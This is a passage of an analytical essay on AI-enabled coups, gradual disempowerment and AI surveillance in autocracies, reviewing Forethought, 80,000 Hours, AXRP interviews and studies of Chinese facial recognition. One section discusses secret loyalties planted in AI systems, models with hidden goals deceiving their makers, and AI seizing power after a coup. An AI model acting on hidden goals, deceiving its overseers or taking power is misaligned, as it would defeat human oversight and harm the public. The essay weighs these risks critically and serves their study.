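Citizens could also gradually lose power without anyone planning a coup. Hadshar's *Extreme power concentration*, a profile of the problem for the careers charity 80,000 Hours, argues that democratic governments serve their citizens partly out of self-interest, because healthy, contented people work more productively, pay more tax and are less likely to rebel. If AI did most of the work and AI companies paid most of the tax, that motive would disappear.

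The idea has a precedent in what economists call the resource curse. Governments funded by oil or minerals need less from taxpayers and are often less accountable to them. The writer Luke Drago calls the AI version the "intelligence curse". A broader form of the argument, called gradual disempowerment, is that economies and states have served human interests largely because they needed human workers, soldiers and officials, and that they may stop doing so as AI takes over each role. Workers would also lose the threat of a strike, which helped win the vote in Belgium in 1893.

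Elections could continue while a few people take power. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Hadshar describes a future in which the candidate who offers the most generous handouts wins, and voters go along with it because they are getting richer. Meanwhile, a small group of oligarchs decides foreign policy and investment and shapes what people believe.

The economic argument explains why a government might lose one reason to treat its citizens well, but not how it would stop answering to voters. Pensioners in rich democracies do little paid work, yet politicians compete for their support because they vote. Norway has earned a great deal from oil since the 1970s and is still a democracy. In the terms of selectorate theory, the winning coalition stays large as long as elections decide who governs, regardless of who pays the taxes. Hadshar suggests that elections might lose their force because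 events move too fast for them, or because lobbying and misinformation distort the vote. Those claims are separate from the economic argument and need their own evidence. The examples of pensioners and Norway are also limited, because both depend on institutions that a working, taxpaying population helps to defend, and no country has yet had to manage without such a population.

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue that AI able to do research could bring a century of technological progress in less than a decade. The "grand challenges" they say this would create include mechanisms that concentrate power, and they warn of a takeover by whichever humans control the most capable AI. To show the effect on decisions, they imagine the events of the twentieth century happening ten times faster. The Cuban missile crisis would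 last 31 hours instead of 13 days, and President Kennedy would have 20 minutes to decide how to respond to the Soviet ultimatum. At that pace, a four-year term of office would contain 40 years of change, and a court case that now takes two years would be out of date long before it ended. People who command fast AI systems could act while legislatures and courts were still gathering information.

MacAskill and Moorhouse add that some protections have to be in place before it is clear who will win. Until then, rivals might agree to share power, but afterwards the winner would have little reason to.

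In the most extreme version of the economic route, a company or country grows until it is richer than the rest of the world combined. No company now earns as much as 1% of world output. If one reached 1% and then doubled in size every year while everyone else grew by 3% a year, it would need about 14 years to reach 99%. That would be extraordinarily fast by historical standards, but governments would have more than a decade to tax, regulate or break up the company. Hadshar accepts that many complications make this outcome less likely, and thinks it would take a concerted effort by somebody with privileged access to the best technology.

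### Whether rivals would have the same AI

On AXRP, Filan raises the objection that other people would have powerful AI too and could use it to stop a plot. Davidson replies that a company would need AI much better than anyone else's, but a head of state would not, because he controls the army's robots and the government's offices. Opponents with equally good AI could analyse his actions and advise people to resist, but they could not install their own software in the army's machines or give their AI a ministry's legal powers.

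That answer is convincing if the president already has a loyal automated army, but it doesn't explain how he got one. While the army is still buying its robots, opponents with good AI could help legislators and judges find the flaw in the command structure and object to it.

Whether a company could seize power depends on the size of its lead. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* estimates that more computing power and better methods together improve the best models each year by as much as a 30-fold increase in training computation would. At that rate, a rival six months behind would have the equivalent of slightly less than a fifth of the leader's computation. This is a real handicap, but it doesn't obviously give the leader the overwhelming superiority that a corporate coup would need. The gap could grow much larger if the leader's AI sped up its own development, which Forethought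 thinks might happen. Hadshar acknowledges that this acceleration might never come or might not last, and that competition might keep bringing better models to the public.

Davidson thinks that having even two independent companies would remove much of the danger, since each could check the other's systems for secret loyalties. Secrets are also hard to keep while companies employ people, and he says that asking staff to keep quiet about a coup would backfire. These protections would weaken if only one company remained or if AI replaced most employees.

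### Slow armies and physical limits

Military coups using AI require armies to hand real force to autonomous systems, and they may be slow to do so. Davidson himself says that a general-purpose model would probably not control weapons directly. An automated military would consist of hundreds of different systems on different equipment, and a plotter would have to make sure that enough of them would obey him. Contractors and military security staff, who already look for foreign spies, would be checking the designs. Davidson says this might be impossible, and he counts it as a reason for hope about corporate coups in particular.

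Forethought's main reply is that competition will push armies to automate. A state that fears losing a war may accept weapons it hasn't properly checked, and may dismiss the danger of a coup as speculative. Someone plotting a coup also needs to control only a fraction of the forces. These points make slow adoption a less reliable protection, but they don't show when it would fail, which could be decades from now.

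Another objection is that a private force would be physically hard to build in secret. AI might design a drone quickly, but making thousands of armed drones takes explosives, metals, electricity and factory space. Suppliers, tax inspectors or satellite images can reveal these things. Forethought answers that a company might openly build factories for ordinary robots and convert them at the last moment. The build-up would then be legal and visible until nearly complete, and it would succeed only if the government had failed to see what the factories could be used for.

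### Legitimacy

Soldiers who seize power belong to the society they are trying to rule, and the country does not function if everyone else refuses to cooperate. Davidson gives the example of a military regime in Ghana that handed power back to a more democratic government because of widespread discontent. AI could weaken this check on power by replacing the people who refuse. But replacing a large part of a country's workforce would require nearly all the capabilities that Forethought assumes. With anything less, a new ruler would still depend on engineers, doctors and power-station workers, who could refuse to work.

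A sitting president who dismantled the checks on his power would have less trouble with legitimacy, because he would already have plenty of it. Davidson expects such a president to use as little force as possible. The president might ignore one court ruling and then another, and send machines to disperse the protest that followed. If nobody could stop him, people would gradually accept that he was in charge.

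Companies start with much less legitimacy, and corporate coups have been rare. American fruit companies helped to arrange coups in poor countries that they dominated economically, but neither Davidson nor Filan knows of an arms manufacturer that used its own weapons to seize power. Davidson thinks this is because manufacturers need soldiers to operate the weapons, and those soldiers are loyal to the state. Several suppliers would also have to conspire. He thinks AI could remove both obstacles. The nearest recent case is that of Yevgeny Prigozhin, who did have his own soldiers. His mercenaries marched towards Moscow in June 2023, but turned back within a day when he made a deal with the Kremlin.

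### AI that is not loyal to anyone

Some researchers worry more about AI seizing power for itself than about people using AI to seize power. The two dangers overlap. A leader who wants an obedient robot army needs to solve the alignment problem, or at least to believe that somebody has. Progress on alignment could therefore make a coup more attractive, because the leader would have good reason to trust his machines. If he were wrong to trust them, the AI might take power from him after the coup.

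Filan argues that the risk of hidden goals ought to deter company executives from giving an AI a secret loyalty. An executive who succeeded would know that such systems can have hidden goals, and should wonder whether this one also had goals hidden from him. Filan says even a 5% chance of that would be a bad gamble for someone who already has a comfortable life.

Davidson replies that an AI able to deceive others may not be inclined to deceive its own maker. The company might have better tests than outside auditors and could be fairly sure of passing on only the loyalty it intended. Companies might also release AI widely despite some risk of misalignment, in which case a secret loyalty would add little to a danger they had already accepted. He concedes that an executive plotting a coup would have to spread his AI through the army faster than he otherwise would, and that anyone seriously worried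 about misalignment would hesitate to do that. This protection depends on how worried the executive is, and someone reckless enough to attempt a coup is unlikely to be especially cautious about misalignment.

### Estimates of the probability

On the AXRP podcast, Davidson put the chance of an AI-enabled coup in the United States at 10%, a figure he called "very made up". He gave about the same number for a takeover by AI itself. He thought some of the conditions for a coup were likely to be met, such as a handful of companies controlling the most powerful systems, but he gave perhaps two others a probability of around 40% each. Somebody would have to be willing to do something outrageous, such as planting a secret loyalty, and the plan would have to work technically. Multiplying the two gives 16%, which he treated as roughly in line with his answer. He then wondered whether his estimate should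 be higher, because a company and a president offer separate routes to a coup.

He attached no date to the estimate and did not derive it from the record of past coups. Forethought counts over 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010 but notes that mature democracies rarely see even an attempt. It expects AI to break this pattern, so past frequencies are a poor guide to the risk. The 10% is best read as a sign of how seriously he takes an argument he helped develop. He is more pessimistic about China and Russia, where he thinks the leaders have already completed at least half of the steps. A coup there might mean making an existing autocracy permanent.

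No one has yet carried out an AI-enabled coup. This is only weak evidence against the theory, which concerns systems more capable than today's, but it also means the theory has not passed any real test. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) propose a useful way to assess such arguments. They treat the first failure, its spread, the failure of safeguards and the loss of any way to recover as separate stages, and ask for evidence at each. They point out that handing decisions to AI does not by itself disempower people permanently, since people may keep the right to overrule or replace the system.

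By that standard the evidence is uneven. Leaders want more power, and small forces have staged successful coups. A few companies build the most capable AI, and at least one has restricted who may use it. But nobody has shown that a secret loyalty in a widely used system could survive serious inspection, or that an army would let one person command enough autonomous weapons to seize a capital. The claim that a ruler could then stay in power indefinitely is even more speculative. Some of the missing steps would leave evidence well before any coup. For example, a government might write a procurement rule that put autonomous weapons under a single official's command, or replace the staff of an electoral commission with one supplier's AI. Auditors might also find a secret loyalty in a product already on sale.

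## The theory of surveillance, censorship and error in autocracies

Even a ruler who needs few supporters has to know who opposes him, and dictators are often badly informed about this. In September 1977 the CIA judged the Shah of Iran's position to be very secure, but sixteen months later he fled into exile. As late as June 1978 the Shah believed that the demonstrators belonged to a fanatical fringe, and Ayatollah Khomeini, who led the revolution, privately doubted that the monarchy would fall. AI surveillance might give rulers the knowledge the Shah lacked, or it might only process the same misleading evidence faster.

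### Why rulers don't know who opposes them

Kuran (1989), in *Sparks and prairie fires*, explains such surprises by preference falsification, which means expressing a political preference in public that differs from one's private preference. In his model, nobody expects to change the outcome alone, so people choose which side to support by weighing the rewards and safety of siding with the stronger party against the self-respect they lose by lying about their views. People who hate the government will therefore support it in public while the opposition looks weak, and switch once the opposition looks strong enough.

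An invented example shows how suddenly this can happen. Ten people all dislike their government. One will protest alone, two will join once two others are protesting, and the other seven each need a different number of protesters, from three to nine. Only the first person protests. But if one of the two who need two others becomes slightly braver and will join a single protester, the third person then joins them, followed by the fourth, and eventually all ten protest. Beforehand, both groups would have looked the same to the police, with one protester and nine apparent loyalists.

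*Sparks and prairie fires* appeared in the year that Eastern Europe's communist governments collapsed, and *Now out of Never* (1991) applied the theory to them. By hiding their dislike of these governments, people had misled everyone, including themselves, about the chances of an uprising. This is a problem for surveillance, because predicting an uprising would have taken more than a list of everyone who disliked the government. The police would also have needed to know how many others had to protest before each person would join, and many people may not know that about themselves.

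Repression makes the ruler's ignorance worse. *The Dictator's Dilemma* (Wintrobe, 1998) points out that a dictator cannot tell whether people admire him or only pretend to because he has power over them. The more they fear him, the less honestly they speak, and the less he knows about his real support. Ceaușescu misjudged his support in this way when he called a rally in Bucharest and expected the crowd to cheer.

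The security forces that frighten people into silence can also stop a revolt, so repression does not necessarily make a ruler less secure. *Is There Really a Dictator's Dilemma?* (Gehlbach, Luo and colleagues, 2024) models both effects together. A ruler sees a public display of support and decides whether to mobilise his security forces, which is costly. The opposition then decides whether to revolt, and it wins only if the ruler is unpopular and has not mobilised.

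Suppose, as an invented example, that 40 of 100 rulers are popular and always draw cheering crowds. The other 60 are unpopular, but fear produces the same crowds for half of them. A ruler who sees a cheering crowd has a 57% chance of being popular (40 out of 70). If the opposition rises whenever its chance of success is above 30%, it will rise against him, and he will lose power 43% of the time unless he mobilises. Mobilising keeps him in power, but in 57% of cases he would have kept it anyway.

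In this model, a very repressive ruler mobilises his forces whatever the crowd does, because they are already in place and easy to use. A mild ruler can believe the crowd's cheers. Rulers in between gamble, and a partly rigged election can improve their odds. With the same numbers, a ruler who designs the election as well as possible survives 82% of the time without mobilising, up from 57%. He must be able to lose the election, because otherwise the opposition would learn nothing from his victory.

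Gehlbach and colleagues assume that the ruler and the opposition see the same evidence. AI could change that by letting the ruler learn how people feel without the public finding out how many others share their views. The political scientist Henry Farrell discusses rulers' desire for such private knowledge in *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain't what it's cracked up to be* (Crooked Timber, 2023), but doubts that machine learning can provide it.

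### Censored data and blind spots

Repression changes the data AI learns from. If people are too frightened to write forbidden posts, moderation software has few examples of what to delete. Yang and Roberts (2023), in *The Authoritarian Data Problem*, argue that censorship and propaganda make a country's data more uniform, and that data from democracies can supply what is missing.

Eddie Yang goes further, arguing that AI has a fundamental limit as a tool of control because the more repression there is, the worse the software will perform (abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Will AI boost autocratic regimes?*, 2023). *Authoritarianism Could Poison AI* (Yang, 2024) adds that more data or computing power alone cannot solve the problem. In *Will AI Create Permanent Dictatorships?*, an interview with the political scientist Rory Truex, Margaret Roberts explains Yang's view that the problem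 could be especially bad in a crisis, when the ruler most needs the software. It may fail then because people who had censored themselves suddenly say what they think, and the model's training data contains little like it.

Foreign data can help, because people on X or Facebook openly write things that Chinese users avoid. But the Carnegie Endowment (2026) cautions that political talk in China uses coded expressions that may not resemble anything on Western platforms. Yang also first made his argument before the latest language models appeared. An LLM trained on uncensored foreign text can follow a written description of what to delete, so it may need far fewer local examples, though it would still have trouble with code words that protesters had just invented.

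This problem affects other kinds of surveillance less. Truex suggests that a shortage of dissidents to train on might also limit face recognition, but a face-matching program can learn from any faces. Location records and private messages may also reveal things that people hide in public, but people are likely to falsify their messages too once they know that the state reads them.

### Rulers who manipulate beliefs

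In *Informational Autocrats*, Guriev and Treisman (2019) use the term for leaders who stay in power mainly by convincing the public that they are competent, rather than by frightening people into pretending to support them. Their examples include Lee Kuan Yew in Singapore, Hugo Chávez in Venezuela and Alberto Fujimori in Peru. Such leaders hold elections, buy or quietly censor the media and harass opponents on invented charges. They avoid open violence because it would damage their reputation for governing well. Lee, for example, recalled ending a student sit-in by cutting off the water and electricity and telling parents that dysentery was about to spread.

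Guriev and Treisman gathered records on dictators who took power after 1945 and lasted at least five years, to see whether dictators had become less violent. Of those who started in the 1980s, 62% had more than ten political killings a year, compared with 28% of those who started in the 2000s. The share who held more than 1,000 political prisoners in their worst year fell from 59% of those who started in the 1970s to 16% of those who started in the 2000s. Human rights groups have become better at recording abuses, which should have pushed the later figures up, so the decline is probably real. But the killings data end in 2015, and rulers can go back to open repression, as Guriev and Treisman think may have happened in Turkey after the failed coup of 2016.

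*A theory of informational autocracy* (Guriev and Treisman, 2020) models a ruler who can spend money on propaganda, censorship, favours for the educated elite, or police. He has to raise the money through taxes, which lower living standards and make him look less competent. If AI makes propaganda and censorship cheaper, he can deceive people while taxing them less. But AI also makes opponents cheaper to find, which makes spending on police more attractive, and in the model repression is a substitute for all the other methods. We therefore can't predict from lower costs alone whether rulers will move towards deception or repression.

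Authorities in Russia and Morocco already detain activists briefly to disrupt opposition events, and a few short detentions damage a leader's image less than a massacre does. Surveillance technology makes it easier to choose whom to detain.

The strategy also depends on the public knowing less than the educated elite. Chatbots could narrow that gap by giving everyone good information. In the interview with Truex, Roberts says that for now AI makes censorship easier, because most people use a few models and China can block the foreign ones and control the rest. Her co-author Jennifer Pan is less worried about propaganda, because people's attention is limited however much of it AI produces.

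### The calibration dilemma

A ruler who relies on his reputation has particular reason to avoid punishing harmless people. In *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026) argue that he cannot avoid it even with AI. Wherever the regime sets the threshold for flagging someone, it trades false positives against false negatives. The innocent people it punishes may turn against it, and the opponents it misses can organise. Anastasopoulos and Lian call this the autocrat's calibration dilemma and say better AI can shift the trade-off but not remove it.

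Their main reason is that serious opponents are rare. A 99% accurate system that scans a million people to find ten threats will catch most of the ten but also flag about 10,000 innocent people. They add that people adapt by using coded language or leaving their phones at home, so a model trained on last year's behaviour goes out of date. The information reaching the ruler is also unreliable, because local officials adjust the figures to please their superiors and vendors exaggerate what their products can do.

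The numbers in this example are illustrative. A country of 10 million people contains 1,000 opposition organisers. A loose system catches 95% of them and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else, while a strict one catches 70% and wrongly flags 0.1%. The last row shows the result if a second, equally accurate system rechecked everyone the loose system flagged, and its errors were independent of the first system's.

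| System | Organisers caught | Organisers missed | Harmless people flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loose | 950 | 50 | about 100,000 | 0.9% |
| Strict | 700 | 300 | about 10,000 | 6.5% |
| Loose, with a second check | about 900 | about 100 | about 1,000 | 47% |

Even under the strict system, more than nine in ten of the people flagged are not organisers. Both systems are still useful, though. If the police picked people at random, only one in 10,000 would be an organiser. Among those the loose system flags, almost one in 100 is, and it reduces the search from 10 million people to about 100,000.

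An LLM could do the second check by reading the messages of all 100,000 people, which would once have taken an enormous staff. This improves accuracy only if the two checks make different mistakes, and they often won't. For example, both might wrongly flag a lawyer who knows many activists and travels a lot. If the second check cleared only half of the harmless people, about 50,000 people would still be flagged, and fewer than 2% of those flags would be right.

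The police can also start with a smaller group. Suppose they screen only 10,000 contacts of known activists, and 300 of those contacts are organisers. The loose system would then flag 285 organisers and about 97 harmless people, so three-quarters of its flags would be right. Anastasopoulos and Lian accept that AI works well when the state already has a suspect, but describe mass screening as a different kind of task. However, the police can move gradually from one to the other, starting with suspects and working outwards through their contacts. This approach would miss anyone with no link to a known activist, which is a serious weakness when a protest draws in people who have never been political.

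Anastasopoulos and Lian write that no amount of processing power can change the arithmetic of rare events. That is true for a given error rate, but better AI may lower the error rate. If the strict system wrongly flagged one in 100,000 harmless people instead of one in 1,000, it would flag only about 100 harmless people, and seven-eighths of its flags would be right. Their better argument is that such accuracy may be impossible. Somebody who will organise a protest next month may not have decided to yet, and until then the data may contain nothing that distinguishes that person from thousands of other discontented people.

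### The end of zero-covid in China

Anastasopoulos and Lian expect regimes to swing between the two kinds of error. A government tightens control at a sensitive moment, provokes anger, and then abruptly loosens control and tries to repair the damage. They call this "threshold whiplash", and their main example is China's zero-covid policy.

For almost three years, phone apps gave people a green, yellow or red health code that could determine whether they were allowed to travel or even leave home. Some people got red codes with no clear explanation or workable way to appeal. In 2022, officials in Henan province reportedly turned the codes of bank depositors red to stop them travelling to a protest about their frozen savings. That October, a protester on a bridge in Beijing hung banners attacking the "dictator", and in November crowds in several cities held up blank sheets of paper in the White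 Paper protests. On 7 December the government dropped most of its restrictions, but it also punished some of the protesters.

On this reading, an automated system made so many mistakes, with so little explanation, that public anger forced the government to retreat. The protests do show that digital control on a vast scale failed to prevent open dissent. But the codes were meant to measure infection risk, not disloyalty, and Beijing gave up a public health policy. Its political surveillance continued and helped the police find people who had protested.

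The protests were not the only pressure on the government. It had already announced 20 measures to relax the rules on 11 November, about two weeks before the largest protests. The Omicron variant was spreading too easily to contain, and lockdowns were damaging the economy. Anastasopoulos and Lian mention the economic strain, but nothing in the episode shows how much the errors contributed. Officials appear to have changed the Henan codes on purpose, so that case isn't really a threshold error and is better evidence that local officials will misuse whatever system they control.

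Anastasopoulos and Lian could fairly reply that people resent a wrong red code whether it was issued over a virus or a protest, and that a system that restricts movement becomes political anyway. But the claim about repeated swings needs more evidence than one dramatic reversal. They also cite China's algorithm registry, where large platforms have had to file details of their recommendation systems since 2022. The registry is evidence that Beijing wants to supervise such systems, but not that officials move a threshold up and down in response to public anger.

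### Rulers who don't mind mistakes

The calibration dilemma assumes that a regime harms itself by punishing innocent people. In 1937 the Soviet leadership gave its secret police quotas of people to shoot or imprison in each region, with little concern for whether they had done anything, and Stalin stayed in power until he died. The very repressive ruler in Gehlbach and colleagues' model similarly mobilises without knowing whether there is any threat. A regime can also reduce the harm that each mistake does to it. A short visit from a polite policeman causes much less anger than a prison sentence, and 1,000 officers each making five visits a day could see all 100,000 people flagged in the example within three weeks.

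Anastasopoulos and Lian argue that false alarms waste resources and create grievances that build up over time. Informational autocrats should worry about this more than rulers like Stalin. The visits also depend on officers who are willing to make them. Lian (2026), in *Authoritarian AI's Last-Mile Problem*, stresses that the people who enforce a regime's orders can shirk, defect or disobey, as some militiamen did in Leipzig in 1989.

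### Fear without accuracy

A surveillance system can frighten people even if it works badly. Anastasopoulos and Lian call this the "panopticon bluff", after Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison in which inmates never know whether the guard is watching them. If people believe the cameras see everything, they censor themselves, so the state has less to do.

The effect may not be a bluff, because a system that gives the police very little help in deciding whom to arrest can still give people a strong reason to stay at home. In the illustrative example, only 0.9% of the loose system's flags are right, but an organiser has a 95% chance of being flagged and a harmless person has a 1% chance. Somebody thinking of organising a protest cares about those two chances, not about how many innocent people the police also bother.

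Anastasopoulos and Lian reply that this kind of calm is fragile. Frightened people hide their grievances, which again misleads the ruler about how much discontent there is. When people see the system fail, for example when a mask defeats a camera, they may lose their fear of it. This is plausible, but a visible mistake could also make people more afraid. The red codes in Henan showed depositors that officials could misuse the system, but also that officials could stop them from travelling at will.

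Of their cases, Iran is the strongest evidence against the view that fear of cameras is enough to control people. The government installed AI cameras to catch women who broke the dress code, but many women kept breaking it. The cameras also didn't prevent the protests of January 2026, which reached all 31 provinces, and the regime survived them by killing people on a huge scale. But nobody can tell from such a case how many smaller protests the cameras had prevented before then.

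## Statistical studies of surveillance AI and unrest

China is a good place to study the effect of surveillance on unrest, because its local police forces bought facial recognition at different times and in different amounts, and the Ministry of Finance keeps a database of government contracts. Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) used these contracts in *AI-tocracy* to test whether unrest leads police to buy the technology, whether the technology then reduces unrest, and whether the firms that win the contracts go on to develop more products.

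### From unrest to contracts

The economists compared Chinese prefectures, administrative areas below the province that usually consist of a city and its surroundings. They took 9,267 cases of unrest between 2014 and 2020 from GDELT, a database that software compiles from news reports around the world. Only about a quarter of the cases were protests. The rest were demands, such as for a change of policy, and threats, such as to boycott. The economists also searched 2,997,105 government contracts from 2013 to 2019 for the names of 7,837 facial-recognition firms and found 28,023 contracts with police and other security agencies. In one 2018 contract, a city police department in Heilongjiang province ordered a system to cover at least 30 million people.

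When unrest in a prefecture rose by one standard deviation, its security agencies' purchases of facial recognition rose by 0.20 standard deviations in the next quarter. Judging by the paper's summary figures, roughly 18 extra events led to 0.7 extra contracts, in prefectures that averaged 1.7 a quarter. Purchases rose only slightly before the unrest. Agencies also bought more high-resolution cameras.

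Unrest and police purchases might have a common cause, such as a factory closure that worries the police and angers the workers. Beraja and colleagues therefore used the weather, which affects whether people protest but not what the police were already planning to buy. They used a statistical program to find which combinations of 18 daily measurements, including rain, thunder and temperature, best predicted unrest. Purchases also rose after unrest predicted from the weather, this time by 0.38 standard deviations.

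That larger estimate is somewhat unreliable. Weather alone barely predicted unrest, and the method worked only because the program could also use whether there was unrest elsewhere in China on the same day. The result also depends on how the program randomly divides the data. Over 100 divisions, the median estimate was 0.24, close to the figure from the simple comparison. An effect of 0.20 to 0.25 is therefore a safer conclusion. The evidence that unrest leads police to buy facial recognition is fairly good.

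### From contracts to less unrest

It is harder to establish whether the technology works, because police buy it where they expect trouble. The economists therefore looked at what happened in prefectures when the weather favoured unrest. If facial recognition helps the police, such weather should lead to less unrest where they have already bought a lot of it than elsewhere.

In a prefecture with an average stock of the technology, weather one standard deviation more favourable to unrest raised unrest by 0.92 standard deviations. Where the stock was one standard deviation larger, the same weather raised unrest by 0.69 standard deviations, about a quarter less. The reduction was more than half where police had bought both facial recognition and many cameras, but cameras alone did not reduce unrest.

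This does not mean that facial recognition cuts unrest by a quarter, because in average weather, prefectures with more of it had almost as much unrest as those with less. The technology may still have reduced unrest in such weather, since police bought more of it in restless places, which would hide some of its effect. But the method cannot be used to estimate how much unrest it prevents overall. The events it prevents may also be the easiest to prevent, because people whose decision to protest depends on the weather are probably not the regime's most determined opponents.

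The estimate is also imprecise. It was not statistically significant at the usual 5% level in the baseline version, but it was when the economists adjusted for population.

A more serious weakness is that the stock of AI, unlike the weather, did not vary by chance. Prefectures that bought more may have had more capable governments or more police. Beraja and colleagues found no significant effect from AI bought by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools, which suggests that local enthusiasm for technology does not explain the result. However, the margins of error are wide enough that the effects of police AI and other AI may not differ.

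The economists also found that police departments hired fewer officers in the year after buying AI, and that more of the new recruits worked at desks. Adjusting for police hiring left the main result almost unchanged. So local recruitment probably does not explain the calm, although hiring records would miss paramilitary troops or officers brought in from elsewhere. The study also had no measure of how harshly the police treated the people they caught. Its result is reasonable evidence that places with more police AI stayed calmer when conditions favoured unrest, but weaker evidence that AI was the reason.

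### Unrest that the news doesn't report

All these estimates depend on news reports, in a country whose government controls the press. A prefecture with few recorded events may be calm, or its officials may be keeping protests out of the news.

Censorship alone could produce the main result in *AI-tocracy* if the police forces that buy the most facial recognition also suppress the most news. Suppose that good weather raises the number of protests from 10 to 20 in each of two prefectures, and that journalists report all of the protests in the first prefecture but only three-quarters of them in the second. A database would show an increase of 10 protests in the first and 7.5 in the second. The effect of weather would seem a quarter smaller in the second prefecture, although both had the same number of protests. That difference is the size of the paper's main result.

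In response, Beraja and colleagues cite earlier research which found that Chinese censors generally leave news of local unrest alone, perhaps because the central government learns from it what its local officials are doing. Their counts of unrest are also close to counts based on Radio Free Asia, a broadcaster funded by the United States. And they got similar results for protests, demands and threats, which censors would presumably treat differently from one another.

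These checks make it less likely that the whole result comes from censorship. But similar overall counts do not show that reporting was equally complete in the prefectures with the most police AI, and a local government that hides protests can also hide demands.

News reports also seem to capture only a small part of the unrest. *CASM* (Zhang and Pan, 2019) used text and images from Chinese social media to identify more than 100,000 protests and other collective actions between 2010 and 2017. That is over ten times the number of events in *AI-tocracy*, although the periods only partly overlap and censors delete social media posts too. Independent tallies can also wrongly suggest that protests have stopped when the person keeping them is detained. Lu Yuyu published daily tallies of protests across China until police detained him in the summer of 2016, and a court later sentenced him to four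 years in prison.

### From contracts to new software

Chinese firms register new software with the government, so the economists could count each firm's products before and after it won its first police contract in a prefecture with recent unrest. Within two years these firms had produced about 10 more products than they otherwise would have, an increase of 49%. About half of the extra products were for commercial customers. The firms had not been growing unusually fast beforehand. They also produced an estimated 4 to 10 more products than firms that won contracts from other public bodies in places with similar unrest, though the lowest estimate was not statistically significant.

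One likely reason is that working for the police gives a firm access to a lot of data, such as street-camera footage, which it can also use to train commercial products. Firms with these contracts were also 3 to 4 percentage points more likely to start exporting. Few of them exported, though, and this estimate gives more weight to firms with many subsidiaries, so it may reflect the success of a few large groups.

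The evidence that police contracts lead firms to produce more software is stronger than the evidence that facial recognition reduces unrest. But it does not establish that repression gives China an advantage in AI generally, because a count of registered products is a poor measure of their quality. Laursen, in *China's AI-Tocracy Quells Protests and Boosts AI Innovation*, also quotes Noam Yuchtman, one of the economists, calling it an open question how far progress in one kind of AI helps with others.

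If all three links hold, unrest leads to purchases of surveillance AI, which reduce later unrest and pay for better tools. This differs from the loop in which control creates mistrust and then more unrest. But the economists did not measure trust, and people in a quiet prefecture may be contented or frightened. The economists also do not claim that AI is the main reason for China's political stability.

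### Less reason to please everyone else

A government that can identify its opponents may also do less for the rest of the population. *To Repress or to Co-opt?* (Xu 2021) models a dictator who doesn't know which citizens oppose him, so he spends money to keep everyone content. Once surveillance identifies the most radical opponents, he can arrest them and spend less on public services.

Xu studied Chinese counties that introduced digital surveillance at different times, comparing changes in counties that had it with changes in counties that did not. Surveillance led local governments to spend more on public security, arrest more political activists and provide fewer public goods.

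Selectorate theory would predict this result if surveillance reduces the number of people a ruler has to satisfy. The result also suggests that when surveillance keeps politics calm, people may get worse services even if the police never bother them. The finding relies on the assumption that the counties would have changed in similar ways without surveillance. An official who had already decided to crack down might have cut services and introduced surveillance as part of the same policy. Xu also studied digital surveillance in general, so the result may not apply equally to AI.

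### Counting surveillance across countries

The best-known count of AI surveillance around the world is Steven Feldstein's index for the Carnegie Endowment (2019), which lists at least 75 of 176 countries as using AI for surveillance. Of these, 64 used facial recognition, 56 used "smart city" platforms, which combine data from cameras and other sensors, and 52 used smart policing. Feldstein compiled the index with one full-time researcher and some volunteers, and called it a snapshot. It counts a country with a small police trial the same as one with cameras on every street.

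Beraja, Kao and colleagues, in *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI*, counted individual sales instead. They confirmed 313 deals among the 1,300 sources in Feldstein's bibliography. They then searched the websites and news coverage of the firms involved, and of other surveillance companies listed in a financial database. Software picked out possible deals and research assistants checked them. They ended up with 1,636 deals between 2008 and 2021, involving 36 exporting and 136 importing countries. Kao lists the study as a working paper that the *American Economic Review* has invited the economists to resubmit.

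China was the largest exporter with 250 deals, about 15% of the total, followed by the United States with 215. Of the 100 largest economies, China sold to 83 and the United States to 57. A small sale counts the same as a national system in these figures, and the economists knew the value of only about 5% of deals. The figures also depend on what companies announce. American firms may be less willing to publicise sales to dictators, but leaving the United States out of the comparison between China and other exporters made little difference.

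According to the study's summary, autocracies and weak democracies are more likely to import surveillance AI, but this is true only relative to their other imports. On average, a mature democracy made 18 deals, compared with about 9 for an autocracy or weak democracy. After adjusting for economic size and distance, the two groups were about equally likely to buy surveillance AI from any given country. Autocracies and weak democracies stood out because they bought less of other advanced technology. The comparison with other technology is rough because it uses broad customs categories that include steam turbines.

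The evidence of a political pattern is better for China's own exports. China was about 22 percentage points more likely to sell surveillance AI to an autocracy or weak democracy than to a mature democracy with a similar economy at a similar distance. Its other technology exports showed no such difference, and neither did American exports of surveillance AI. Beraja and colleagues cannot say whether the pattern is due to price, Chinese subsidies or features that suit repressive governments. It existed before 2018, when some American firms began cutting off certain customers.

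### Imports, unrest and elections

Autocracies and weak democracies were also more likely to buy surveillance AI from China in years of unrest. A one-standard-deviation increase in unrest raised the chance of a deal that year by 7 percentage points, or by 9 to 10 points after adjusting for trends, trade and the size of the economy. There was no similar increase in mature democracies or in purchases of American surveillance AI. Purchases of Chinese weapons also rose in years of unrest, which fits the idea that these governments were looking for tools of repression.

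Beraja and colleagues think this suggests that unrest causes the purchases. The evidence is weaker than it is for China's own police, whose contracts mostly came in the quarter after the unrest. Yearly data cannot show whether the unrest or the deal came first, and a government might have started negotiating long before either. The definition of unrest is also very broad. Its 18.4 million events worldwide include investigations and expressions of disapproval as well as protests and violence, so a year of heated but ordinary politics could count as a year of unrest.

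Elections tended to get worse in the countries that imported the most surveillance AI during unrest. Among 46 autocracies and weak democracies, a one-standard-deviation increase in these imports was associated with a 0.56-point fall in an index of election quality between the mid-2000s and about 2020. The index covers problems such as harassment of the opposition and media bias. The fall is large because the index's standard deviation among such countries is only about 0.6.

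The economists suggest that a government seeking more control may buy cameras and weaken elections at the same time, and they do not claim that surveillance AI caused the decline. The link was about as strong for American technology, though less certain, so it does not seem to depend on anything specific to Chinese systems. The paper is inconsistent about what counts as high unrest. The text defines it as anything above the median, but a table note uses a threshold of one standard deviation above the mean. With only 46 countries, the choice could affect the results.

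Of the 21 countries that imported more than the median amount during high unrest, one later became a consolidated democracy, compared with five of the 23 that imported less. If imports had no effect, a gap at least this large in the same direction would occur by chance about 11% of the time.

### Before ChatGPT

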